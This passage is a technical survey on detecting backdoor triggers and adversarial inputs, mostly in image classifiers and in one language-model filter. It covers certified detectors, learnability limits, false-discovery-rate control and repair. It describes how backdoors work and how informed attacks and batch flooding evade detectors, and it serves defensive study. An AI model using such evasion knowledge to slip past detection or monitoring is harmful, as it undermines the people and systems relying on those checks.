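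The formula also holds if V counts only realistic photographs, which are a tiny part of all pixel combinations. Even then, the required number of samples would fall to CIFAR-10's 50,000 only if there were fewer than about 1.6 trillion realistic images, and there are surely far more.

A better reply to the birthday argument is that real attacks are restricted. A backdoor is useful only if it works on new images, so the network must be able to learn the trigger from the training data. A network can learn "a yellow square means speed limit" from a few hundred examples. If the trigger is instead membership in a secret random pool of 10,000 images out of a million ordinary ones, the network can only memorise the members it has seen. Most of the attacks that the birthday argument relies on would therefore fail.

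This reply makes detection plausible but does not prove that any particular detector works. Pichler and colleagues' example with points in a plane showed that an attacker can evade a fixed, public detector without using exotic distributions.

Pichler and colleagues accept that detection can work in specific scenarios, but they call designing a universal detector "an exercise in futility". They conclude that a detector needs explicit assumptions about the data or the attack, and that much published work omits them.

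### When clean samples are enough

Researchers working on out-of-distribution detection have studied which assumptions would suffice. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) call the problem learnable if a single algorithm, given enough clean samples, gets as close as desired to the lowest achievable error for every permitted pair of distributions. The number of samples needed must not depend on the pair.

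If clean and anomalous images can overlap, detection is not learnable in general. The best decision in the overlap depends on how common anomalies are there, and clean samples contain no information about that. Without overlap, detection is learnable only under further conditions. For fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues prove that it is then learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but the result does not show how many samples are needed, and Pichler and colleagues' figures suggest that the number could be absurdly large. Fang and colleagues' more practical result is that detection is learnable when the anomalies differ clearly from the clean images in both content and style. They advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

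Pichler and colleagues link the two problems with another theorem. Roughly, out-of-distribution detection on whole data sets is learnable exactly when a detector that has enough clean samples but doesn't know the attack can do almost as well as one that knows both P₀ and P_b.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition by letting the number of samples depend on the clean distribution. Even then, disjoint distributions are not enough, which disproves a conjecture from the earlier conference version of Fang and colleagues' paper. Any finite set of clean images leaves gaps, and the defender cannot know whether a gap contains more clean images or an attack. (A detector that knew P₀ exactly would have no such trouble, because it could flag anything impossible under P₀.)

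A detector can catch every anomaly if all anomalies are more than some distance g from every possible clean image. It accepts a query only when the query lies within g of a clean sample, and its false-positive rate falls towards zero as clean samples accumulate. This reverses the usual asymmetry, in which the firmer guarantee is on false positives. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove learnability for disjoint distributions when either the clean or the anomalous density is smooth enough.

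The number of samples needed can be impractically large in high dimensions. If clean features filled a ball of radius 2g in ResNet18's 512-dimensional feature space, covering it would take at least 2⁵¹² samples, or about 10^154. Real features occupy far less space. For backdoors, the minimum distance is a larger problem, because an attacker who trains the network also decides where triggered images lie in its feature space.

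### A robust detector implies a robust classifier

For adversarial alterations, one can limit the attacker by the size of the change. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, shows that detection under such a limit is harder than it looks. Call a detector robust on an image at distance r if it accepts and correctly labels the image itself, and either flags or correctly labels every altered version within distance r. From any such detector, one can build a classifier that never abstains and is robust at distance r/2:

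1. Run the detector on the query. If it accepts the query, return its label.
2. If it flags the query, search all images within r/2 of the query for one that the detector accepts, and return that image's label.
3. If there is no such image, return a random label.

Suppose an attacker changes an image of a stop sign by at most r/2. If the detector accepts the altered image, its label is correct, because the altered image is within r of the original. If the detector flags the altered image, the search in step 2 must succeed, because the original is within r/2 of the altered image and the detector accepts the original. The search may find a different image, but that image is at most r/2 + r/2 = r from the original, so its label is also correct.

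The classifier is impractical because it has to search too many candidate images. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can move by up to two steps in either direction, there are 5^3072 candidates, or about 10^2147. Tramèr argues that the result still matters because the construction needs no extra data, and evidence at the time suggested that a lack of data, rather than computation, limited robust classifiers. A detector whose claimed robustness implies a surprisingly robust classifier is therefore either a breakthrough or less robust than its designers believe.

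Readers can apply this test to published results. The false-positive rate, the miss rate and the classifier's ordinary error add up to an upper limit on the share of images where the detector fails. For example, on CIFAR-10, Raghuram and colleagues' JTLA had a false-positive rate of at most 20% and a miss rate of at most 19% for alterations of Euclidean length up to 4, and the classifier's error was 5%. These total 44%, so JTLA would be robust on at least 56% of images, which implies a classifier that is equally robust at length 2. The best classifier that Tramèr knew of was robust on 10% of images at that length. Of the 14 detectors he examined, 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed.

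Tramèr's main explanation is that most of these papers tested fixed attacks and took the results as evidence about all attacks. Other researchers later broke many of the detectors. Proven results fit the theory much better. One certified classifier was robust on 39% of CIFAR-10 images for changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value, and a certified detector was robust on 37% for changes of up to 8/255.

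Tramèr also proves the converse: a classifier robust to attacks of size r/2 can be turned into a detector robust to attacks of size r, though the detector is computationally inefficient. Allowing a system to abstain therefore roughly doubles the size of attack it can withstand and, on current evidence, does little more.

The theorem does not apply to backdoor detectors, because they have to catch only one trigger, such as a yellow square, rather than every change of a given size. A high detection rate for that trigger therefore does not imply robust classification. The theorem also does not apply to stickers if their size is measured in adjacent pixels. Two small stickers in opposite corners add up to a change that no single small sticker could make, so the step where the proof adds the two distances fails.

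### Results against informed attackers

LIRA and M-attack, the two attacks built to defeat detectors like SCM, lowered its AUROC on German traffic signs from 0.99 for the plain patch to 0.86 and 0.82, respectively. If clean and triggered scores are normally distributed with equal variance, the detection rate at a 5% false-positive rate falls from 95% for the plain patch to about 45% for LIRA and 36% for M-attack. At a 1% false-positive rate, SCM would detect about 21% of LIRA triggers and 15% of M-attack triggers.

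These figures do not guarantee a minimum detection rate, because another attacker could evade detection more often than the two that Xian and colleagues tried. They acknowledge that no defence can work against every attack.

### A certificate for small, robust triggers

Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *CBD*, do prove a limit on misses for some backdoors. (They are a different group from Xian and colleagues, despite the similar names.) Their certified backdoor detector judges a model before anyone uses it, so it never sees a query. It computes one statistic for the model:

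1. For each class, take one image that the model assigns to that class.
2. Add random noise with standard deviation σ to the image many times, and record how often the model returns each label.
3. Average these frequencies over the images, and take the largest average.

In a network without a backdoor and with three classes of sign, moderate noise changes few labels, so each label's average frequency is about 0.33, and so is the statistic. In a backdoored network, the attacker's label also covers the area around triggered images. If the trigger is a small change, that area reaches close to clean images. Suppose the attacker's label is "speed limit", and the network gives it to 40% of noisy stop signs, 40% of noisy warning signs and all noisy speed-limit signs. The average frequency of "speed limit" is then (0.4 + 0.4 + 1)/3, or 0.6.

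To set a threshold, the defender needs the statistic's values for benign models but has no such models. Xiang and colleagues therefore train up to 100 substitutes, called shadow models, with the same architecture as the suspect model, using only the defender's small set of clean images. They use the shadow models' statistics as a calibration set to compute a conformal p-value for the suspect model.

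Let t be the resulting threshold. Let π be the lowest probability, over the images in step 1, that the model still gives the attacker's label to the triggered image after noise. The detector is certain to raise an alarm if:

length of trigger < σ(Φ⁻¹(π) − Φ⁻¹(t))

With σ = 1, π = 0.95 and t = 0.5, this certificate covers every trigger shorter than 1.64. Unlike RPP's certificate, it follows from its proof. If noisy copies of the triggered image keep the attacker's label and the clean image is close to the triggered one, noisy copies of the clean image must often get that label too.

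The defender does not know the trigger's length or π, but can still conclude from the certificate that, if there is no alarm, any backdoor in the model must have a trigger that is longer or more fragile than the condition allows. A yellow square can easily exceed the allowed length. On a 32 × 32 image with values from 0 to 1, a 3 × 3 pixel patch that changes every colour value by 0.5 has a length of 2.6.

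Xiang and colleagues tested random triggers of length at most 0.75. The certificate covered up to 98% of them on German traffic signs and CIFAR-10, 84% on house numbers and 40% on Tiny ImageNet. For more familiar triggers, the table shows the share of backdoored models that the detector caught, with the share covered by the certificate in brackets. Xiang and colleagues set aside the shadow models with the highest statistics as outliers, which lowers the threshold. The columns differ in how many of the 100 shadow models they set aside.

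| | GTSRB, none set aside | GTSRB, 20 set aside | CIFAR-10, none set aside | CIFAR-10, 20 set aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets square | 75% (5%) | 90% (15%) | 50% (5%) | 75% (25%) |
| Chessboard pattern | 95% (80%) | 95% (85%) | 100% (90%) | 100% (100%) |
| Blended pattern | 80% (20%) | 95% (35%) | 45% (30%) | 60% (40%) |
| Honest models flagged | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% |

Setting outliers aside weakens the false-positive guarantee. With a nominal target of 5% and 100 shadow models, Xiang and colleagues' theorem bounds the average false-positive rate at 5.9% if no outliers are set aside and at 24.8% if 20 are. The 25% measured on CIFAR-10 is close to the second bound. The theorem assumes that shadow models tend to have higher statistics than honest models. They did on all four data sets, probably because they have less training data.

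The certificate does not cover WaNet because noise too easily disrupts its slight warping. Xiang and colleagues found that adding noise to each query and taking a majority vote quickly disabled WaNet on two data sets, with little loss of ordinary accuracy. They also suggest combining certified detection with certified training methods, which keep a network from learning a trigger. Every backdoor might then be either strong enough to detect or weak enough to disable. For now, a large trigger such as the Post-it note can escape both methods because, as Pichler and colleagues point out, the training methods cover only very small triggers.

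### Certified detection of patches

A sticker or Post-it note covers only a small part of the image, so it limits the attacker in a different way. *PatchGuard++* (2021) defines provable detection for an attacker who knows everything about the model and the defence, and who may change every pixel inside one square placed anywhere in the image. Against this attacker, the system must always return a correct label or raise an alert.

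*Minority Reports Defense* (2020) achieves this by covering parts of the image. In simplified form, the method slides a grey mask, larger than any permitted patch, across the image and classifies each masked copy. If all copies get the same label, it returns that label. Otherwise, it flags the query. For a 32 × 32 image and patches of up to 5 × 5 pixels, 100 positions of a 7 × 7 mask are enough to cover every possible patch completely at least once.

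Suppose the network labels all 100 masked copies of a clean stop sign correctly. An attacker then adds a patch that one of the masks hides entirely. That masked copy is identical to the one made from the clean sign, so the network still labels it "stop" and cannot label all 100 copies "speed limit". This argument does not depend on how the network was trained, so it also covers a backdoor whose trigger is a small patch, although these papers consider only attacks on models without backdoors.

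The operator can use labelled clean images to estimate how often the guarantee applies. If all 100 copies are correct for 850 of 1,000 signs, the operator can be 95% confident that the guarantee covers at least about 83% of signs. *PatchCensor* (2021) argues that guarantees of this type are statistical in practice, because nobody can check the condition on a query whose true label is unknown. The 83% is also an average over signs, and an attacker who can choose which sign to alter may choose one that the guarantee does not cover.

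The method produces a false positive for every clean image whose copies disagree, which could be up to 15% of the signs in this example. A smaller mask would cause fewer disagreements but protect only against smaller patches. *Minority Reports Defense* demonstrated its method on CIFAR-10 and two sets of small greyscale images. According to *ScaleCert* (2021), the certified methods of the time had low certified accuracy on large data sets and were hardly practical.

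### SAFER and the false acceptance rate

*SAFER* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter for language models that puts no limit on the trigger. The filter controls a false acceptance rate, formally defined as the expected share of accepted inputs that carry a trigger. The paper's introduction describes this rate as the share of triggered inputs that get through, which is a different quantity. If 10 of 1,000 inputs carry triggers, a filter that accepts everything has a false acceptance rate of 1% under the formal definition but misses every attack.

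In the main experiments, 20% of inputs carried triggers and the target was 10%. Out of 1,000 inputs, a filter could accept 720 of the 800 clean ones and 80 of the 200 triggered ones and still meet the target, while missing 40% of attacks.

SAFER needs no examples of the attack because it learns about the attack from a batch of unlabelled inputs:

1. Compute a score for each input in the batch and in a clean calibration set, and estimate the density of the scores in each.
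2. Estimate the share of clean inputs in the batch. A tenth of clean inputs should have p-values above 0.9, which mark the most ordinary scores. If 80 of 1,000 inputs do, about 800 are clean.
3. For each input, estimate the probability that it is clean, which is the clean share times the clean density at its score, divided by the batch density there. With a clean share of 0.8 and densities of 0.02 and 0.10, the probability is 16%.
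4. Accept inputs in order of this probability, for as long as the average estimated probability of a trigger among accepted inputs is at most the target.

Step 2 uses the theorem's assumption about the attack, which is that no triggered input has a p-value above the cut-off, here 0.9. If an attacker makes triggered inputs score exactly like clean ones, SAFER estimates that the whole batch is clean and accepts all of it. In the experiments, that would give a false acceptance rate of 20%.

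The guarantee is also only asymptotic. Even for the smoothest densities the theorem covers, the possible excess over the target includes one term for the calibration set and one for the batch. Each term is an unknown constant times √(ln n)/n^(1/4), where n is the number of inputs in that sample. Without the constant, the term is 0.47 for 1,000 inputs and still 0.12 for a million. Hu and colleagues name the lack of a finite-sample bound as a limitation.

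SAFER stayed close to its target in tests with two language models, three data sets, four attacks and two scores. Its average false acceptance rate exceeded 10% in 13 of the 48 cases and was never above 11.7%. SAFER can still miss many attacks at such rates. In one case, the rate was 10.4% and SAFER accepted 99.9% of clean inputs, which implies that it also accepted about 46% of triggered inputs.

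Hu and colleagues also tested the SCM score with the threshold rule of Xian and colleagues. For a rare-word trigger in news articles, this combination flagged only 4.8% of clean inputs, but its false acceptance rate was 20.8%. Together, these figures imply that it accepted almost every triggered input.

SAFER can't decide about any input until it has collected a batch. A bank could screen a day's loan applications this way, but a car approaching a stop sign has to check each image as it arrives.

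## From one query to a stream of queries

A bound on the false-positive rate applies to each query separately, so false alarms accumulate as a service answers more queries. Suppose the sign classifier serves a fleet of cars and receives a million queries a day, 100 of which carry a trigger. With α = 1% and a detection rate of 90%, the detector catches 90 attacks but also flags about 10,000 of the 999,900 clean queries. Less than 1% of the alarms are real, so a reviewer has to check about 112 images for each attack found, even though the false-positive rate is 1% as intended.

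### How the volume of alarms changes

The table shows the effect of changing α if clean and triggered scores follow normal distributions of the same width and the detection rate is 90% at α = 1%. The last three columns give the share of alarms that are real for different numbers of attacks per million queries.

| α | Detection rate | False alarms per day | 100 attacks | 1,000 attacks | 10,000 attacks |
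|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98% | about 50,000 | 0.2% | 1.9% | 16% |
| 1% | 90% | about 10,000 | 0.9% | 8.3% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 70% | about 1,000 | 6.5% | 41% | 88% |
| 0.01% | 46% | about 100 | 31% | 82% | 98% |

Half of the alarms are real when α roughly equals the share of attacks multiplied by the detection rate. The operator doesn't know that share, and the attacker can change it from day to day. At α = 0.01%, the exact binomial rule also requires about 30,000 clean images.

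The number of false alarms also depends on which images happen to be in the calibration set. With 1,000 calibration images and α = 1%, the expected number per day has a standard deviation of about 3,100 across calibration sets. For any one set, the number varies by only about 100 from day to day, so an operator who gets 14,000 false alarms on the first day will probably get about 14,000 every day until someone recalibrates the detector.

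### The false discovery rate

Let R be the number of queries the detector flags and V the number of those that are clean. The false discovery proportion is V/R, or zero if there are no flags, and the false discovery rate is its expected value. The false-positive rate is instead the fraction of clean queries that the detector flags. In the example above, the false-positive rate is 1% and the false discovery rate is about 99%.

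In *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) describe the false discovery rate as roughly the share of investigation effort that is wasted. They warn that too many false alarms cause alert fatigue and erode trust in the system.

### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure takes a batch of m queries and a target q for the false discovery rate:

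1. Compute a conformal p-value for each query and sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the k-th smallest with the limit qk/m.
3. Find the largest k for which the p-value is within its limit, and flag the k queries with the smallest p-values.

For ten queries and q = 10%, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on:

| Rank k | p-value | Limit | Within limit? | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
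| 1 | 0.004 | 0.01 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.02 | no | yes |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.03 | yes | yes |
| 4 | 0.060 | 0.04 | no | no |
| 5 to 10 | 0.19 to 0.95 | 0.05 to 0.10 | no | no |

The second query's p-value is over its own limit, but the procedure still flags the query because the third query's p-value is within its limit. A rule that flags every query with a p-value of at most 0.10 would also have flagged the fourth.

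The limits come from an estimate of the false discovery proportion. If the detector flags every query with a p-value up to t, it flags at most about mt clean queries on average. If it flags k queries in total, the estimated false discovery proportion is mt/k. The procedure picks the largest k for which this estimate is at most q.

#### Rare attacks need a very large calibration set

No conformal p-value can be smaller than 1/(n + 1). *Beyond Validity* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) points out that the procedure therefore flags either no queries or at least m/(q(n + 1)) of them. For a million queries, 1,000 calibration images and q = 10%, that minimum is 9,991 queries. The 100 attacks could not reach it on their own, even if each outscored every clean image.

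In the paper's example, with 1,000 calibration images, 1,000 queries and q = 10%, a score that ranks every anomaly above every normal image detects all the anomalies if there are ten, but if there are five, the detection rate is at most 3.1%.

The operator needs about 100,000 calibration images for the 100 attacks to be enough. Splitting the day into smaller batches doesn't help on average, because the requirement depends on the share of queries that are attacks, not on their number.

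That figure assumes perfect separation. With the normal scores from the first table, meeting a 10% target for the false discovery rate requires a threshold that only about 1.7 clean queries in a million exceed. At that threshold, the detector catches about 15 attacks a day instead of 90, with one or two false alarms. Setting the threshold also requires more than 600,000 calibration images.

Whether the procedure flags a query also depends on the rest of the batch, and an attacker can exploit this. Suppose the calibration set is large enough and an attacker submits 9,000 very strange images. The procedure flags them all, which raises the limits, so it also flags about 1,000 clean queries. The false discovery rate is still 10%, but the reviewers have 10,000 images to check.

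### One calibration set for the whole batch

All p-values in a batch are computed from the same calibration images, so if those images happen to have low scores, every clean query gets a p-value that is slightly too small. Bates and colleagues prove that the p-values of any two clean queries have a correlation of 1/(n + 2), and that applying the same transformation to both p-values doesn't change this correlation.

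With 1,000 calibration images, the correlation between two clean queries' p-values is only 0.1%, but it applies to every pair. With n calibration images, the variance of the sum of m clean queries' p-values is therefore 1 + (m − 1)/(n + 2) times what it would be if the p-values were independent. If the batch is three times the size of the calibration set, the variance is about four times as large.

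This dependence invalidates Fisher's combined test, which checks whether a batch contains any anomalies and needs independent p-values. Bates and colleagues show that at a nominal 5% level, the test raises a false alarm 20.5% of the time when the batch is three times the size of the calibration set. For the unluckiest tenth of calibration sets, the false-alarm rate is at least 72%. The formula that gives the 20.5% figure gives an average rate of about 48% for a million queries and 1,000 calibration images. One correction is to divide the statistic's deviation from its mean by √(1 + m/n), where m is the batch size and n is the calibration set size, before comparing it with the usual cut-off.

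The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can be applied to conformal p-values without correction. Bates and colleagues prove that these p-values are positively dependent in a way that keeps the procedure valid. At level q, its false discovery rate is at most q times the share of clean queries in the batch. The proof assumes that the clean queries are independent of one another and of the calibration images, and the bound holds on average over calibration sets.

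### The false share in one batch

An operator who runs one batch with one calibration set may see a false discovery proportion far above the average. Song, Jin and Candès (2026), in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, bound the proportion in the batch itself. Their method uses the fact that, if there are no ties, the joint distribution of clean p-values depends only on n and m:

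1. Draw n + m random numbers, treat n of them as calibration scores and m as queries, and compute the p-values.
2. Repeat this many times, and find a curve G(t) such that, with probability 1 − δ, the share of p-values at or below t stays under G(t) for every t.
3. For the real batch, divide mG(t) by the number of queries with p-values of at most t. The result is an upper bound on the false discovery proportion.

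Suppose that, under G, at most 40 clean queries can have p-values below 0.02. If the operator flags 100 queries in the batch at that threshold, at most 40 of the flags are false. The bound holds for all thresholds at once, so the operator can look at the results before choosing a threshold.

Benjamini–Hochberg does not allow the target false discovery rate to be chosen after seeing the results. In an experiment on selecting drug candidates, Song and colleagues started with a 5% target and raised it in steps of five percentage points until the procedure selected at least 5% of the candidates. The true share of false selections was higher than the final target.

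In a simulation with 1,000 calibration points and 1,000 queries, a tenth of them outliers, the new bound held at every threshold in 96 of 100 runs, above the guaranteed 90%. Because the bound covers every threshold, it can be loose at any particular one. The method also assumes exchangeable data, and Song and colleagues leave changes in the traffic to future work.

### Using time and place

Attacks may cluster, for instance when someone puts stickers on all the signs at one junction. Benjamini–Hochberg treats equal p-values alike wherever they come from, so it does not use this information. *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2026) gives a method that uses such side information and still controls the false discovery rate.

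Their method pairs each query with a clean image from a separate "mirror" set. It computes conformal p-values for both and divides them by the same weight, which is larger where anomalies seem common. If the query is clean, either member of the pair is equally likely to have the smaller value. The mirror images that win with small values therefore estimate how many clean queries do the same. At each threshold t, the estimated false share is:

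(1 + mirror images that win with a value ≤ t) / (queries that win with a value ≤ t)

If 40 queries and 3 mirror images win, the estimate is (3 + 1)/40, or 10%. The method can learn the weights from the batch itself, as long as swapping a query with its mirror image would not change them. The guarantee holds for finite samples but requires as many mirror images as queries, so a daily batch of a million would need a million extra clean images.

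### Deciding one query at a time

A detector in a car has to judge an image of a stop sign immediately, so it can't wait to analyze a full day of queries together. Online methods control the false discovery rate by giving each query its own limit as it arrives, based on what the detector has flagged so far. In the simplest version, the limits used so far may add up to at most q times the number of flags, or q if there are no flags yet. Each flag after the first raises this maximum by q, which leaves more for later queries.

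The budget starts at 0.1 when q = 10%. With 1,000 calibration images, a limit below about 0.001 can never lead to a flag, so the starting budget covers only about 100 queries. Even at 100 flags a day, the limits for a million queries would average 0.00001, which again requires about 100,000 calibration images. Hennhöfer and colleagues note that online methods are more cautious than batch ones because they must decide without seeing later p-values.

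The proofs for many of these methods, including LORD++ and SAFFRON, assume independent p-values or a limited form of dependence. P-values that share a calibration set are not independent. The calibration-conditional p-values of Bates and colleagues fix this, since clean queries are independent once the calibration set is given. However, the adjustment raises the smallest possible p-value, so at δ = 10% the operator needs about 4.6 times as many calibration images. *e-GAI* (2025) instead builds online control on e-values, which are non-negative numbers that average at most 1 for clean queries. *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (2025) adds feedback on earlier decisions.

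Consecutive video frames cause a separate problem because they show the same sign. One snowy stop sign could set off 30 alarms in a second, and adjusting for the shared calibration set does not prevent this.

### Noticing that the traffic has changed

A conformal test martingale tests for changes in the traffic, such as those a new camera causes. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) describes it as gambling against the uniform distribution of the p-values. One version starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it by 0.5/√p after each query, where p is the query's p-value. A p-value of 0.04 multiplies the capital by 2.5, and one of 0.81 multiplies it by 0.56.

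If the p-values are independent and uniform, the multiplier averages 1, so the bet is fair. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the capital ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the stream runs. Six p-values of 0.04 in a row would raise the capital from 1 to 244 and trigger the alarm.

The bet is fair on average, but the capital usually shrinks while nothing changes. After 1,000 ordinary queries it is typically around 10⁻⁸⁴. If a tenth of the queries then start to get p-values of 0.001, the alarm would come after about 1,900 more queries, compared with about 45 if the capital were still 1. *Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) covers conformal versions of two standard remedies, the CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts procedures. CUSUM measures growth from the lowest point the capital has reached. Such procedures limit how often false alarms occur, rather than the probability that one ever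 occurs.

Ville's bound applies if each query's p-value comes from comparing that query with all earlier ones, with ties broken at random. Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that the bound may fail if queries are instead compared with a fixed calibration set. Such a set always differs a little from the true clean distribution, and a bettor who learns the difference can profit from it even if the traffic never changes.

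If queries are compared only with earlier ones, the capital doesn't grow when every car has the new camera from the first day, because the queries all resemble one another. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) demonstrates this failure. Even when the shift came slightly later, only a small fraction of the martingales detected a change that cut accuracy by more than 10%. The paper also shows that these martingales do not generally separate harmful shifts from harmless ones. This kind of bet would also miss 100 attacks among a million queries, because it would lose more on the ordinary queries than it gained on the attacks.

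### Updating the threshold from human review

If people review the flagged queries, their labels show what the attacks look like. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, use such labels to bound the miss rate. (The "false positives" in their title are missed anomalies, because they count clean images as positive.)

1. At first, an expert labels every query.
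2. The system uses the labelled anomalies to estimate the miss rate at each threshold, and adds a safety margin that holds for all thresholds and all times at once.
3. It chooses the highest threshold at which the estimate plus the margin is at most 5%.
4. From then on, the expert labels every flagged query and a random 20% of the others. Each anomaly among the others counts five times in the estimate, to make up for those nobody checked.

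The resulting bound on missed attacks assumes independent queries, a stable distribution of anomalies and correct labels. If the experts overlook invisible triggers, the estimated miss rate will be too low.

The method also needs many anomalies. In simulations, the system found its first usable threshold after about 354 anomalies, which took 1,770 queries when 20% were anomalies and 14,167 when 2.5% were. At 100 attacks per million queries, experts would have to label about 3.5 million images before the detector could accept anything by itself, and roughly 200,000 a day after that. These simulations used a smaller margin than the theorem requires, so a system with the full guarantee would take longer.

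The method puts no limit on false positives. With the normal scores from the first table, a 5% miss rate means flagging 2.5% of clean queries, or 25,000 a day.

When the anomalies change, old labels become misleading, so Vishwakarma and colleagues also test a version that uses only a window of the most recent anomalies. A shorter window adapts faster but leaves a wider margin, so the detector flags more clean queries.

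*ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) also updates the score, by training a small network on the labelled anomalies. With CIFAR-10 as the clean data, this raised the acceptance rate for clean images by over 40% in some tests while keeping the miss rate below 5%. When the anomalies changed, however, the miss rate temporarily rose above 5%, at first by more than with a fixed score, because the network had specialised in the old anomalies. The theorem covers a variant that estimates the miss rate only from labels collected after the latest training, but the experiments used all labels and a smaller margin.

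### Refuse, review or repair

The harm from a false positive depends on what happens to a flagged query. A photo-sorting service can refuse to label the image, which briefly annoys the user. But if a car ignored flagged signs and passed 200 signs a day, at α = 1% it would wrongly ignore two of them on average, and one might be a stop sign. *Kill it with FIRE* (Ahlers, Passon et al., 2026) argues that a car cannot ignore a sign with an adversarial sticker, because it still needs the correct prediction. Refusal would also let anyone make the car ignore a stop sign by sticking something strange on it, without knowing of any backdoor.

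At 30 seconds an image, a person would need 84 hours to review the 10,089 daily alarms in the opening example. This is worthwhile if catching one attack is worth more than the time spent on about 112 reviews. A review that evening is too late to help the car that has already passed the sign, but it can lead someone to remove a sticker or withdraw a backdoored model. Benjamini–Hochberg suits this kind of delayed investigation.

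The third option is to repair the prediction. Ahlers and colleagues' method, FIRE, relies on a trigger shifting the features at some layer by roughly the same vector in every image. It subtracts an estimate of that vector from the query's features and runs the rest of the network on the result. They tested seven attacks on three combinations of data set and network, estimating the vector from 100 pairs of clean and triggered images. At the best layer, accuracy on triggered images was within 1% of clean accuracy in over half the cases. In the worst case, on German traffic signs, accuracy was 84.1% on triggered images and 97.5% on clean ones.

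Those results used known triggers. If the trigger is unknown, FIRE can compare the average features of triggered and clean images, but it still needs a set of triggered images. The images the detector flags could supply that set, but in the opening example 99% of them are clean, so the difference in averages would mostly reflect how unusual clean images differ from typical ones. Someone would have to review the flagged images first, or the operator would have to collect them at a much stricter threshold.

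Repair makes false positives less harmful, because a clean image may keep its correct label. If repair made the label wrong for 5% of the clean images it was applied to, a 1% false-positive rate would add only 0.05 percentage points to the classifier's error. Repair cannot help with a Swedish information sign, because none of the network's labels is correct for it. The car then needs a cautious default, such as slowing down until it has a clearer view.
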